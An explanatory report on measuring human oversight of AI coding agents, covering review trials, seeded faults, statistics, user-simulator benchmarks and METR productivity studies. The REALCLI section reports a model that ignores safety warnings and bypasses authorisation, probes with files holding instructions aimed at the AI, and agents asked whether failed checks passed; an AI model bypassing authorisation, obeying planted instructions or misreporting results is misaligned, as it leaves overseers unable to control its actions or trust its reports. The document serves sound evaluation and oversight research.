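A comparison has to count the tasks that developers give up on. In the SWE-chat dataset, a language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. However, the dataset misses sessions whose output the user abandoned. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

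Human minutes are hard to record accurately. The time figures in SWE-chat leave out any period of more than two minutes in which neither the user nor the agent acts, so they may miss ten minutes a developer spends reading a diff, which is exactly the work a team wants to measure. In an experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed a hidden fault and for 43% where they missed it. Session time can also overcount human minutes, because it includes time when the agent works and the developer does something else. Asking developers to note their time at the end of each task is crude but covers reading.

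The reason for each correction should be recorded, because some corrections result from a gap in the developer's request or a change of mind rather than a failure by the agent. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends recording the type of correction along with the number of interventions, active time, review burden, and whether people accepted or rolled back the result. A team can use these measures to tell whether faster coding has saved work or just shifted it to reviewers.

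### Testing what developers understand

Developers' understanding of the code is also worth measuring because the team may have to repair it when the agent can't. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) uses the term comprehension debt for code that a team accepts before its developers can explain, change and maintain it safely. The other measures won't reveal this debt until somebody has to work on the code.

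It isn't enough to ask developers how well they understand an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested 54 students on websites they had just built. The students had been randomly assigned to work with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. They then answered up to 12 questions without access to their full code, such as what a function was for or what would happen if a line changed. Finally, they extended their websites without the agent. This last task is closest to real maintenance, but its score partly depends on the quality of the code each student started from, so the researchers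 adjusted for how well the first version worked.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants write one short program alone and another with a chat model. For a third program, they read only the task description. The researchers then planted small errors in all three, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and recorded how many each participant found and how fast. The third program is the baseline, because participants had not seen its code before. If a developer finds errors in her generated code no better than in code she has never read, she has learned very little from generating it. Participants didn't know about the error search while programming, because knowing might have led them to study the code more closely than usual.

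*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes something like an oral exam for a complete piece of work. The people responsible explain its design and behaviour to an independent auditor without AI help, and development stops if they can't. A software team could use a lighter version by picking a few merged changes each month and asking whoever merged them to predict what the code does in one unusual case. The team then runs the code to check the prediction.

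### Code that survives

Baumann and colleagues also measure how much of an agent's code people keep. They follow each line through the session and compute two percentages:

coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit / all lines the agent produced

code survival = agent lines in the commit / agent lines left when the agent finished

Unlike the other measure, coding efficiency also counts lines that the agent itself later replaced. Both measures can rise when a developer pays less attention, as in this invented example.

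| | Developer reads closely | Developer commits unread |
|---|---|---|
| Lines the agent writes first | 80 | 80 |
| New lines that replace ones she objected to | 20 | 0 |
| Lines she then deletes | 24 | 0 |
| Agent lines in the commit | 56 | 80 |
| Coding efficiency | 56/100 = 56% | 80/80 = 100% |
| Code survival | 56/80 = 70% | 80/80 = 100% |

The agent's first draft is the same in both columns. The careless developer gets perfect scores and keeps every fault her colleague removed.

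In the real data, coding efficiency was 65.0% for vibe coding and 55.9% for collaborative sessions, and code survival was 69.9% and 62.6%, respectively. Baumann and colleagues point out that vibe coding's higher efficiency may come from better-targeted code or from users who check the code less closely. Either explanation could also apply to the rise in overall efficiency from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% in September, and the mix of users and agents changed over that period too.

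Discarded lines usually seem to stay discarded. When the researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, the code had not reappeared in any form in 92 of them. Some of the discarded code may still have been useful, for instance as a rough version that helped the developer see what she wanted. A team can use the two percentages to find sessions worth examining, but shouldn't reward anyone for raising them.

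### Two patterns on 40 tasks each

Suppose a team tries two collaboration patterns on 40 comparable tasks each. In pattern A, the agent implements each task and a developer reviews the result. In pattern B, the agent and developer work together in small steps. All the numbers are invented.

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 32 | 36 |
| Failures the team noticed | 4 | 3 |
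| Escaped faults | 4 | 1 |
| Human hours | 20 | 30 |
| Correct results per human hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Pattern A wins on correct results per hour, but the 20 hours don't include dealing with the faults that escaped. If each takes *f* hours to trace and fix, the human time per correct result is

A: (20 + 4*f*) / 32

B: (30 + *f*) / 36

B takes less time per correct result when

(30 + *f*) / 36 < (20 + 4*f*) / 32.

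Multiplying both sides by 36 × 32 gives

960 + 32*f* < 720 + 144*f*

240 < 112*f*

*f* > 2.14.

So B takes less time per correct result than A once an escaped fault takes more than about 2.1 hours to deal with. At five hours per fault, the figure used earlier for ordinary code, A takes 1.25 hours per correct result and B takes 0.97.

A team that has to finish all 40 tasks should also count the failures it noticed. If redoing one takes *r* hours, finishing everything takes 20 + 4*f* + 4*r* hours with A and 30 + *f* + 3*r* with B, so B takes less time when 3*f* + *r* > 10. If *r* is one hour, B takes less time only when each escaped fault adds more than three hours.

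These thresholds depend on very few faults. If pattern A had let three faults escape and pattern B two, with everything else in the first calculation unchanged, the threshold would rise from 2.1 hours to about 5.5. If the two patterns were equally prone to faults, five faults would still split four to one or more unevenly by chance about 36% of the time. The comparison is a good reason to test pattern B properly, but not yet to switch all the team's work to it.

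### Planning a trial

Random assignment keeps developers from saving pattern B for harder tasks, which would make it look worse than it is. The team lists tasks that suit either pattern, pairs those of similar size and risk, and tosses a coin to decide which task in each pair uses which pattern. A developer should agree to do both tasks before the toss, because people may otherwise quietly drop tasks assigned to a pattern they dislike. If the developer switches patterns halfway through a task, the task still counts toward the pattern it was assigned, because having to switch is part of how that pattern performs.

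Both groups need the same model version, harness, instruction file and permissions throughout. Doing the two tasks of each pair within a few days of each other keeps the change from affecting mainly one group if the vendor retires a model during the trial. Someone who doesn't know which pattern produced a result should check it against the acceptance conditions. The team writes down its main measure before the first task so nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards.

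Every change needs the same follow-up period, for example 90 days after the merge. The team records each fault's severity and how long it took to surface. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues to track defects similarly, and notes that such figures lag behind the problem. By the time they show that a pattern is letting faults through, the team may have used that pattern for months.

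### Seeded faults and false alarms

A team can get results the same day by using seeded faults, which are errors planted on purpose. The team puts these faults into some changes, mixes those changes with correct ones, and counts how many faults reviewers catch under each oversight pattern.

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is a good model. Each of 36 participants worked with an agent on six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the available checks missed in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment also pointed out the fault. The order of these conditions varied between participants. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions, so participants had reason not to rely on them.

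Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of hidden faults, depending on the task. With only two or three faults, a trial's result would depend heavily on which ones the team chose. It's better to use many, preferably modelled on bugs the team has had, and to give both groups the same ones. The order should also be random, because one obvious fault may make people more alert on the next task. The numbers are small, but participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, and only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

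A reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault, so a trial also has to measure false alarms, the correct changes that reviewers reject or try to fix. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of faults and reject 10% of correct changes. In a trial with 50 faulty and 50 correct changes, they would reject 40 faulty changes and 5 correct ones. In ordinary work, perhaps 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. The same reviewers would then reject 40 faulty changes and 95 correct ones, so most of their rejections would be wrong. They might also look less closely when faults are so rare, in which case a trial with many faults would overstate the share they catch in ordinary work.

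Developers should know that some changes contain planted faults, but not which ones. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, but it affects both groups, so the difference in catch rates between the patterns is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The changes with planted faults should be kept in a separate copy of the repository that cannot be released.

### How many reviews a trial needs

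Suppose the current pattern catches 60% of seeded faults and the team wants to detect a rise to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, known as the significance level. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which is the trial's power. The usual approximation for the number of reviews of faulty changes in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 81.2,

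which rounds up to 82. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power, and 0.7 is the average of the two catch rates. Reviews of correct changes come on top of this. A smaller improvement needs a much larger trial. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take 356 reviews per group.

The formula assumes that the reviews are independent. Eight reviews by the same developer aren't, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each developer does *m* reviews with one pattern and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the team has to multiply the number by

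1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

If each developer does eight reviews and the correlation between reviews by the same developer is 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, so each group needs 82 × 1.7 ≈ 140 reviews, or 18 developers. Having each developer do more reviews reduces the number of developers needed but increases the total number of reviews.

| Reviews per developer | Reviews needed per group | Developers needed per group |
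|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 46 |
| 8 | 140 | 18 |
| 20 | 238 | 12 |

The correlation of 0.1 is itself an assumption, which the team can check in a small pilot.

Ignoring this problem can make an effect appear where there is none. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four setups for AI code review on the same eight cases, and a result about planted defects disappeared after a correction for clustering. With the test Kwon used, a result would have been significant only with at least six cases in favour of one setup and none against. Kwon concludes that the design could not have shown an effect, so the lack of a significant result doesn't mean there isn't one.

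Real escaped faults are rarer than missed seeded ones, so comparing patterns by real escaped faults takes more tasks. If faults truly escape in 10% of tasks under pattern A and 2.5% under pattern B, as in the invented comparison, the same formula gives about 163 independent tasks per pattern instead of 40.

Few teams have 36 developers available for a comparison. A smaller team can have each developer review with both patterns in random order, so that differences between careful and careless people largely cancel out. With the same correlation, and assuming that the better pattern helps everyone equally, about 74 reviews per pattern would be enough. Six developers could reach that number by each doing 13 reviews under each pattern, with different faults in the two halves so that nobody sees the same fault twice. Habits may still carry over. A developer who has spent two weeks checking small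 steps may keep reading closely when she returns to reviewing whole changes, which would make the two patterns look more alike than they are.

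## Testing agents with simulated developers

A user simulator is a script or language model that plays the developer, so researchers can run hundreds of sessions without taking developers' time. Several benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents this way. Their results depend on how the simulator generates its messages and how closely it resembles a real developer.

### Why a recorded conversation can't be replayed

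Developers can be imitated by sending their messages from a recorded session to a new agent in the same order, but this works only until the new agent does something different from the recorded one. In a fictional recording from the web shop, the developer asks for the gift-card balance page, and the agent limits the number of wrong codes per customer account. In her second message, she tells it to count by network address instead, and in her third, she tells it to commit the change.

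A new agent might count by network address from the start. It would then receive a correction for a mistake it hadn't made, and might break working code trying to obey it. Another agent might first ask whether expired cards should show a balance, and receive the recorded answer about network addresses.

The simulator therefore needs a description of what the developer wanted and when she would bring it up. In this case, it would be given the requirement to count by network address and would raise it only if the agent asked or counted another way. A language model told only to act like a developer who wants a balance page could also react to the agent, but it might invent requirements, and then each agent would face a different task.

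### SWE-Together: real sessions turned into tests

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 109 tasks that researchers at Meta built from 11,260 recorded sessions with coding agents. Each task starts from the original version of the repository and the developer's first message. A language model then plays the developer. After every turn, it receives a summary of what the agent did, wrote and changed in the code, and then chooses one of five actions. The model also has the original developer's goals, the conditions under which the developer raised each one, and its own earlier decisions.

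| Action | Purpose | Invented example from the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| No-op (the default) | Let the agent continue | It is already counting by network address |
| Question | Ask for clarification | "What happens to cards with no expiry date?" |
| Redirect | Correct an unproductive course | "Visitors have no account. Count by network address." |
| New requirement | Add a follow-up request | "Show the expiry date too." |
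| Check external | Have the agent look at something outside its current work | "Look at the error log first." |

Staying silent doesn't use up any of the original follow-up messages, so the simulator can still send them later.

To score the code, the researchers wrote a rubric of weighted goals for each task and froze it before testing any agent. A judging model inspects the finished repository and marks each goal as met or not. The score is the sum of the weights of the goals met, and a run passes if it scores at least 0.85. For example, if the balance page has goals weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that misses only the 0.2 goal scores 0.8 and fails.

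Wu and colleagues didn't rely on tests alone because a test can reject a correct solution written differently, or miss a requirement the user added later. They also measured how much the simulated user had to correct the agent:

User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × nudges

A nudge is a softer hint, such as a sceptical question. Two corrections and one nudge give 2.2. A second measure, Intent Coverage, checks the simulator:

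Intent Coverage = 0.7 × recall + 0.3 × precision

Recall is how fully the simulator passed on the original developer's requests, and precision is how well its messages stayed within them.

Seven models did every task twice in the same harness.

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed both times | User Correction per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 52% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
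| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 48% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 46% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 42% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 35% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 29% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 26% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

Models that passed more often generally needed less correction (correlation −0.92), which Wu and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis that stronger agents need less steering. Some of this correlation is built in, because the simulator corrects an agent when its work goes wrong, and such work is also more likely to fail. The amount of correction still adds information beyond the pass rate, since GPT-5.5 passed slightly more often than the two GLM models but needed slightly more correction.

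With 109 tasks, chance could move a pass rate by up to about nine percentage points either way, so the ranking of models with similar scores is uncertain. The original developers' changes passed only 78% of the time. About 35% of the goals those changes missed concerned the process, such as explaining the cause of a bug before editing, which finished code cannot show.

Intent Coverage was between 0.68 and 0.72 for every model, which suggests that the simulator behaved similarly with each agent. But recall was only about 0.73, so the simulator left out or only partly conveyed a good deal of what the original developers had asked for.

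The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the simulator. Four annotators saw 156 pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and picked the one they thought involved a real user. In 312 judgments, they chose the simulated session 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 40.5 to 51.6%). Guessing would give 50%, so the annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat the 312 judgments by four people as independent.

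The test shows that the simulator's messages look plausible, but not that the original developer would have sent messages at the same moments or accepted the same code. Checking that would require real developers to work with the same agents on the same tasks.

### What a 0.97% conversion rate leaves out

Only one recorded session in 103 became a task. Wu and colleagues wanted tasks they could reproduce and check, and many sessions lacked something this required, such as a recoverable version of the code. The low conversion rate is therefore not a flaw in itself, but several of the filters removed situations in which human oversight matters a lot.

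The researchers dropped sessions whose main work depended on live services, deployments or private credentials, where carelessly approving an action can do the most harm. They also dropped sessions in which the human wrote most of the final change, so the benchmark hardly covers developers who write the core of a change themselves. They favoured public, mature repositories and required an outcome they could check. This leaves out much exploratory work, in which a developer discovers what she wants by looking at rough versions.

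The simulator can't interrupt the agent during a turn, edit files or see what a page looks like. If the agent starts reformatting unrelated code, the simulated developer finds out only after the turn ends.

A team can check how much of its own work the benchmark covers by counting how many of its last 50 sessions would pass these filters. If only five would, the rankings provide little evidence about how well agents would do in the other 45.

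### RealCLI: the same task with and without a user

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark of 101 command-line tasks, each run in two ways. In one, the agent receives the full instructions at the start and works alone. In the other, it starts with part of the instructions, and a simulated user supplies the rest during the session. Only 12 of the tasks are in the software engineering category. The others include system administration, data analysis and office documents.

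The simulated user works from a script with about 16 pieces of information and six probes, which are situations designed to test how the agent collaborates. A language model decides when to use them. It may paraphrase the information but must quote the core of each probe exactly, and it must not end the session until it has delivered everything. It must not hint at the right response, for instance by suggesting that the agent double-check something.

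The probes and some background checks cover five dimensions of collaboration.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | The user can follow plans, progress and results | Many errors have one cause, which the agent should name |
| Steerability | The user can redirect the agent, and her limits stay in force | A limit from an early message must still hold later |
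| Observation and recovery | The agent checks its results and recovers from failures | A command reports success but has changed nothing |
| Trust calibration | The agent is honest about risks, limits and unfinished work | A check has failed, and the user asks whether everything passed |
| Safety and risk awareness | The user keeps control of harmful or unauthorised actions | A file contains instructions aimed at the AI |

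Liu and colleagues tested 11 models in three harnesses, which makes 33 configurations, and averaged the scores over three runs.

### How the joint score can magnify a small difference

The joint score multiplies task success, *R*, by collaboration quality, *S*. *R* is the share of tasks whose final result passes the checks when the simulated user takes part. Calculating *S* takes several steps.

Each probe or background check belongs to a scenario that appears in several tasks. In one task, the agent passes the scenario only if it meets every item on a checklist. Across all tasks with that scenario, the agent scores 1 if it passed at least 75% of the time and 0 otherwise. The researchers average these ones and zeros within each dimension, in two stages, and then average the five dimensions:

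*S* = (understandability + steerability + observation and recovery + trust calibration + safety) / 5

*J* = *R* × *S*

Claude Opus 5 in the Terminus-2 harness had the best joint score. Its five dimension scores were 85, 40, 89, 43 and 43%, which average about 60%. It completed 62.4% of the tasks, so *J* is 0.624 × 0.602 = 37.6%. Because the joint score multiplies two separate averages, *R* and *S*, it isn't the share of runs that went well in both respects.

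A scenario appears in about 12 tasks on average, so an agent that passes it nine times gets full credit, and one that passes it eight times gets none. Suppose two hypothetical agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One handles each scenario correctly in nine of its 12 tasks, and the other in eight. The first gets a collaboration score of 100% and a joint score of 60%, while the second gets 0% on both.

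Real agents' chances of passing vary from scenario to scenario, but the threshold still widens the gaps between agents. Suppose one agent has a 70% chance of passing any scenario in any task, and another has an 80% chance. With 12 independent attempts, the first reaches the threshold in about 49% of scenarios and the second in about 79%. If both complete 60% of their tasks, their joint scores average about 30% and 48%. Without the threshold, the scores would be 42% and 48%, so the threshold triples the gap from about 6 to 18 percentage points.

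A score of zero can therefore be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% for safety in Terminus-2, and Liu and colleagues say it ignores safety warnings and bypasses authorisation. But an agent that behaved safely in two-thirds of its attempts at every scenario would also score 0%. A team choosing between agents should look at the pass rate for each scenario, especially those that matter most in its work.

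The paper gives two figures for the best average score, 49.2% and 52.7%, but the results table supports 49.2%, and 52.7% appears only in the introduction. The 49.2% is the average of Claude Opus 5's success alone, success with the user and joint score across the three harnesses. The joint score is easier to interpret because the average mixes three different quantities. Claude Opus 5's joint score averaged about 32% across the harnesses. The table also has an error in the row for the model Hy3 in Codex, where a task success of 27.7% and a collaboration score of 2.0% should give a joint score of about 0.6%, not 8.4%.

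### What changed when the user took part

Adding a simulated user didn't reliably raise pass rates. In Claude Code, the 11 models passed an average of 46.8% of the time with the user and 47.4% without. In Codex, their average pass rate was 3.4 points higher with the user. Changes for individual configurations ranged from a gain of 15.7 points for Qwen3.8 Max in Codex to a loss of 10.9 points for Hy3 in Terminus-2.

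Individual results changed much more than the average did. In Claude Code, 17.9% of matched runs went from failure to success when the user took part, and 18.5% went from success to failure. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. In SWE-Together, Claude Opus 4.8 passed one run and failed the other on about 22% of tasks, although nothing about the test had changed.

In REALCLI, the solo agent received a complete specification that somebody had already written, while the simulated user mostly delivered the same information in pieces, with traps added. The comparison therefore shows that agents could, on average, cope with receiving the information gradually, not that developers add nothing. A fairer test of a developer's contribution would give the solo agent only the vague first request.

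Agents handled some kinds of steering much better than others. They followed successive changes of requirement in 98.8% of the scenarios that tested this, but kept to earlier constraints in only 54.4% and handled conflicting instructions correctly in 29.3%. When an agent failed to keep a constraint, the finished files violated it in 91.3% of cases. Where the checklist also covered what the agent had said about the constraint, the agent had said everything it should have in 53.3% of these cases. A developer who adds a requirement late in a session should therefore also check the files against the earlier ones, whatever the agent has said about them.

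Among successful runs with the user, 91.0% failed at least one collaboration scenario. An agent could have this failure rate and still pass most scenarios, because each task had six. With a 67% chance of passing each one, it would pass all six only 9% of the time.

### Requirements revealed over time

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of giving requirements gradually. The Scale AI researchers took 75 tasks from existing benchmarks. Their simulated user starts with a brief request, inspects the agent's files and adds requirements one at a time. They modelled it on users who write short messages and criticise details until satisfied, a common type in SWE-chat, the dataset of recorded sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions and 26.7% with the simulated user. GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

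The user's manner explains only a small part of this. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the demanding user with a neutral one who gave the requirements when asked, Claude Opus 4.8 still solved only 29.3% of tasks, compared with 22.7% in the matching test with the demanding user.

REALCLI may have found no such fall partly because of its rules for ending a session, though the two benchmarks also use different tasks. Its simulator must deliver every piece of information before it closes the session. In SWE-INTERACT, an agent could submit its work before receiving all the information, and Kimi K2.6 usually did so after the first correction. When a model classified the causes of 287 failures, about a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements and about a third for technical mistakes. About 12% were for requirements that the simulator had never stated, which the researchers count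 as probable faults of the benchmark.

### Users who edit the code

Developers often change the code themselves while the agent is working. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. In its benchmark, a simulated user inserts a small, plausible but deliberately wrong edit near the code the agent is working on, with a message about the change. The researchers confirmed that even the known correct fix fails when combined with this edit.

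Across nine models, the share of bugs solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8 points, while MiniMax M2.7 lost 13.8 and dropped from third place to eighth. A team whose developers often edit alongside the agent therefore can't rely on a ranking from tests in which agents worked alone.

The 7.7 points aren't an estimate of how much ordinary editing lowers the agent's performance, because most developers aren't trying to break the fix. What the agent should do is also debatable. In 63.3% of failed runs, it kept the user's conflicting code, which Tan and colleagues treat as a failure to adapt. But an agent that silently reverts a developer's deliberate change is overruling her. In a real session, the best response would often be to explain the conflict and ask the developer how to proceed.

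### Different types of user

A correct change can still be useless to the person who asked for it. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a background that adds requirements to the task. For example, a shop owner can't install software, and a student needs an explanation of the fix. A run succeeds only if the code passes the original task's checks and the agent meets all the added requirements. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, succeeded on 48% of 100 tasks.

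Some failures would matter to real users. In one run for a shop owner, the agent undid its change to test that it could be undone but didn't restore it afterward, so there was nothing to deliver.

When the researchers removed the user's background and extra requirements, GPT-6 Luna's success rate rose from 19% to 45%. This gap probably overstates the difficulty that such requirements usually add, because the researchers looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna could solve in their original form but failed with a user background. The groups of users are also too small, and their tasks too different, to rank the groups by difficulty. For example, the simulated founders had only four tasks in total.

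*SWE-Journey* (2026) also varies the user, with four types drawn from real interactions, and generates long tasks automatically to produce more turns.

### Building whole projects

Most of these benchmarks have the agent change an existing program. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) has it build a whole project from an ambiguous request, and includes 480 tasks in 12 programming languages. The simulated user can reveal hidden constraints but answers only from a prepared set of facts, so it can't invent requirements or give away the solution. The six models tested usually reproduced the visible behaviour but struggled with hidden constraints, unusual cases and fitting the parts of a long project together. The developer of a new gift-card system could miss similar problems if she judged it by clicking through the pages, since the parts she can't see are the most likely to be wrong.

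### How a simulator can mislead

The best comparison of simulated and real users comes from outside coding. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of the user, using the same agent and the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did and were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. The simulators that rated the agent often rated it higher than people did.

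Such differences can change how often an agent succeeds, but they may be larger or smaller in coding, where a developer has files and error messages in front of her and often knows more about the task than a customer does. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that direct comparisons of real and simulated users are rare even for other kinds of conversation.

An overly cooperative simulated user favours agents that ask questions. In an invented example, agent A always asks about a missing detail, and solves 70% of tasks if it gets a useful answer and 40% if it doesn't. Agent B never asks and solves 50%. With a simulator that always answers usefully, A solves 20 percentage points more tasks than B. If real developers give a useful answer a fraction *a* of the time, A solves 40 + 30*a* percent, which is better than B only when *a* is above one-third. A team that knows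 its developers answer most questions can trust the simulator's ranking, but the ranking may be wrong for overnight runs, when developers are less likely to answer.

Telling a simulator to be less helpful is unlikely to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues argue in a position paper that more prompting isn't enough, because real users have expectations they never voice and change their minds partway through a task. They suggest building simulators from developers' recorded histories. A study by Suh and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, supports this approach, finding that simulators based on real behaviour produced better assistants than models only told to play a role.

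A simulator can also help the agent by accident. It usually has the full solution requirements, so a question such as "Does it work with expired cards?" may reveal a case the agent had missed. Liu and colleagues had a second model check for leaks and other departures from the script, and it found no harmful ones in 98.0% of the audited sessions. That model could miss the same problems as the simulator, so it would be worth having a person read a sample too.

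The opposite problem is a simulator that creates unnecessary work. In one PersonaCodeBench session, the agent had already fixed the bug, but the simulated user kept seeing an empty list of changes and asked three times for new evidence. The agent inspected the same files three times and reran its tests twice, so an evaluation based on the number of turns would have penalized the agent for work the simulator caused.

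Using models as judges adds another source of error. In REALCLI, Claude Opus 4.8 scores agents against the collaboration checklists but is also one of the models under test, and another Claude model came first. That result could reflect favouritism, and Liu and colleagues report no comparison with human judges that could rule it out. About a third of the checklist items use evidence from the files or the system, which overrides anything the agent said. The rest depend on the judge's reading of the conversation. In SWE-INTERACT, ordinary tests and the original scoring rules decide whether a task succeeded, but a model scores how many goals each version covers. The researchers noticed that this model scored plans more leniently than finished code.

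None of these simulators gets tired or learns the codebase over several weeks. In one SWE-INTERACT session, the simulated developer ran 332 commands to inspect the agent's work. A person would have needed most of a day to do that, and would probably have started skimming long before the end. Benchmarks with such simulators can't measure approval fatigue, or whether developers review changes to a feature faster after writing part of it themselves.

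### Which design questions simulation can settle

Simulation works best for testing what an agent does in a situation that a team can specify exactly, but the team needs human participants to study how working with the agent affects people.

| Question about the arrangement | What simulation can show | What needs real developers |
|---|---|---|
| Do the developer's limits stay in force? | Whether the agent still keeps them after ten more messages | Whether developers remember to state them |
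| Should the agent ask more questions? | Whether answers improve the code, and which questions it asks | How long answering takes, and how often the answer is useful |
| Should developers edit alongside the agent? | Whether the agent notices and preserves an edit | How often edits conflict with its work |
| Should a person approve each command? | Which commands reach the person | Whether she reads them |
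| Does small-step work lead to better review? | Whether the agent stops after each step | Whether developers catch more faults and understand the code |

The most reliable use of simulated developers is in regression tests, which check that an update hasn't made the agent worse. The web shop's team could write a scripted session in which the developer tells the agent not to change the checkout code, adds several requirements, and then asks for something easiest to do by changing that code. A program would then compare the checkout files with the originals, so the result wouldn't depend on a judging model.

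One run of this test isn't enough. Suppose the agent respected the limit in 18 of 20 runs before an update and in 13 of 20 afterwards. If the update had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 13% of the time. GPT-5.5 cost roughly $10 a run in SWE-INTERACT. At that price, the team could extend both sets to 100 runs for about $1,600. Getting the same number of sessions from developers would take weeks.

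A team choosing between two agents or settings should repeat the test with different simulated users, such as one who answers every question, one who answers late and one who sometimes gives a wrong answer. If the same option does best each time, the choice probably doesn't depend on how the simulated user behaves. If the best option changes, the team needs to know which of these users its developers resemble.

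A team can check whether its simulator behaves like real developers by having a few developers do some of the same tasks. It should compare how often the developers and the simulator correct the agent, when they speak up and which results they accept. If the developers push back in nearly half of turns, as users in SWE-chat did, and the simulator does so in only 10%, the simulator probably accepts the agent's work too readily, and the team should adjust it before using it to compare agents.

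## What experiments and field data on developers show

Studies of developers address four questions that matter for oversight: whether AI tools save time, whether some ways of working with them are better than others, whether writing more code leads to more useful software, and whether developers keep the understanding they need to supervise an agent.

### METR's 2025 trial

The most direct way to find out whether AI saves developers time is to randomly assign which tasks they may use it for. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict quality standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs and requested features,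 and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

For tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they couldn't use any generative AI, including autocomplete. Developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to either group, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. In studies that count commits or lines of code, AI can change the measure of output, since it may write longer code or split the same work into more commits.

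The researchers defined the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The table applies this result and people's expectations to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
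| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The measured figure also comes from the developers, who reported their time after each task, yet at the end they still believed that AI had made them faster. A team that asks its developers for an overall impression may therefore get a different answer from one that has them record their time on each task.

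Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and couldn't settle the other ten. They warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help in the same setting. These developers knew their code very well, which left an agent less to contribute. Only 44% had used Cursor before.

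An earlier experiment found a large gain under nearly opposite conditions. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) had developers write a small web server from scratch, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data. Both results can be right for the tasks studied, but neither is strong evidence about an agent from 2026.

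### Why the second trial couldn't settle the question

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the estimates in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2 to +39% |
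| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38 to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15 to +9% |

Both newer estimates suggest that AI saves time, but both intervals include no change. The larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

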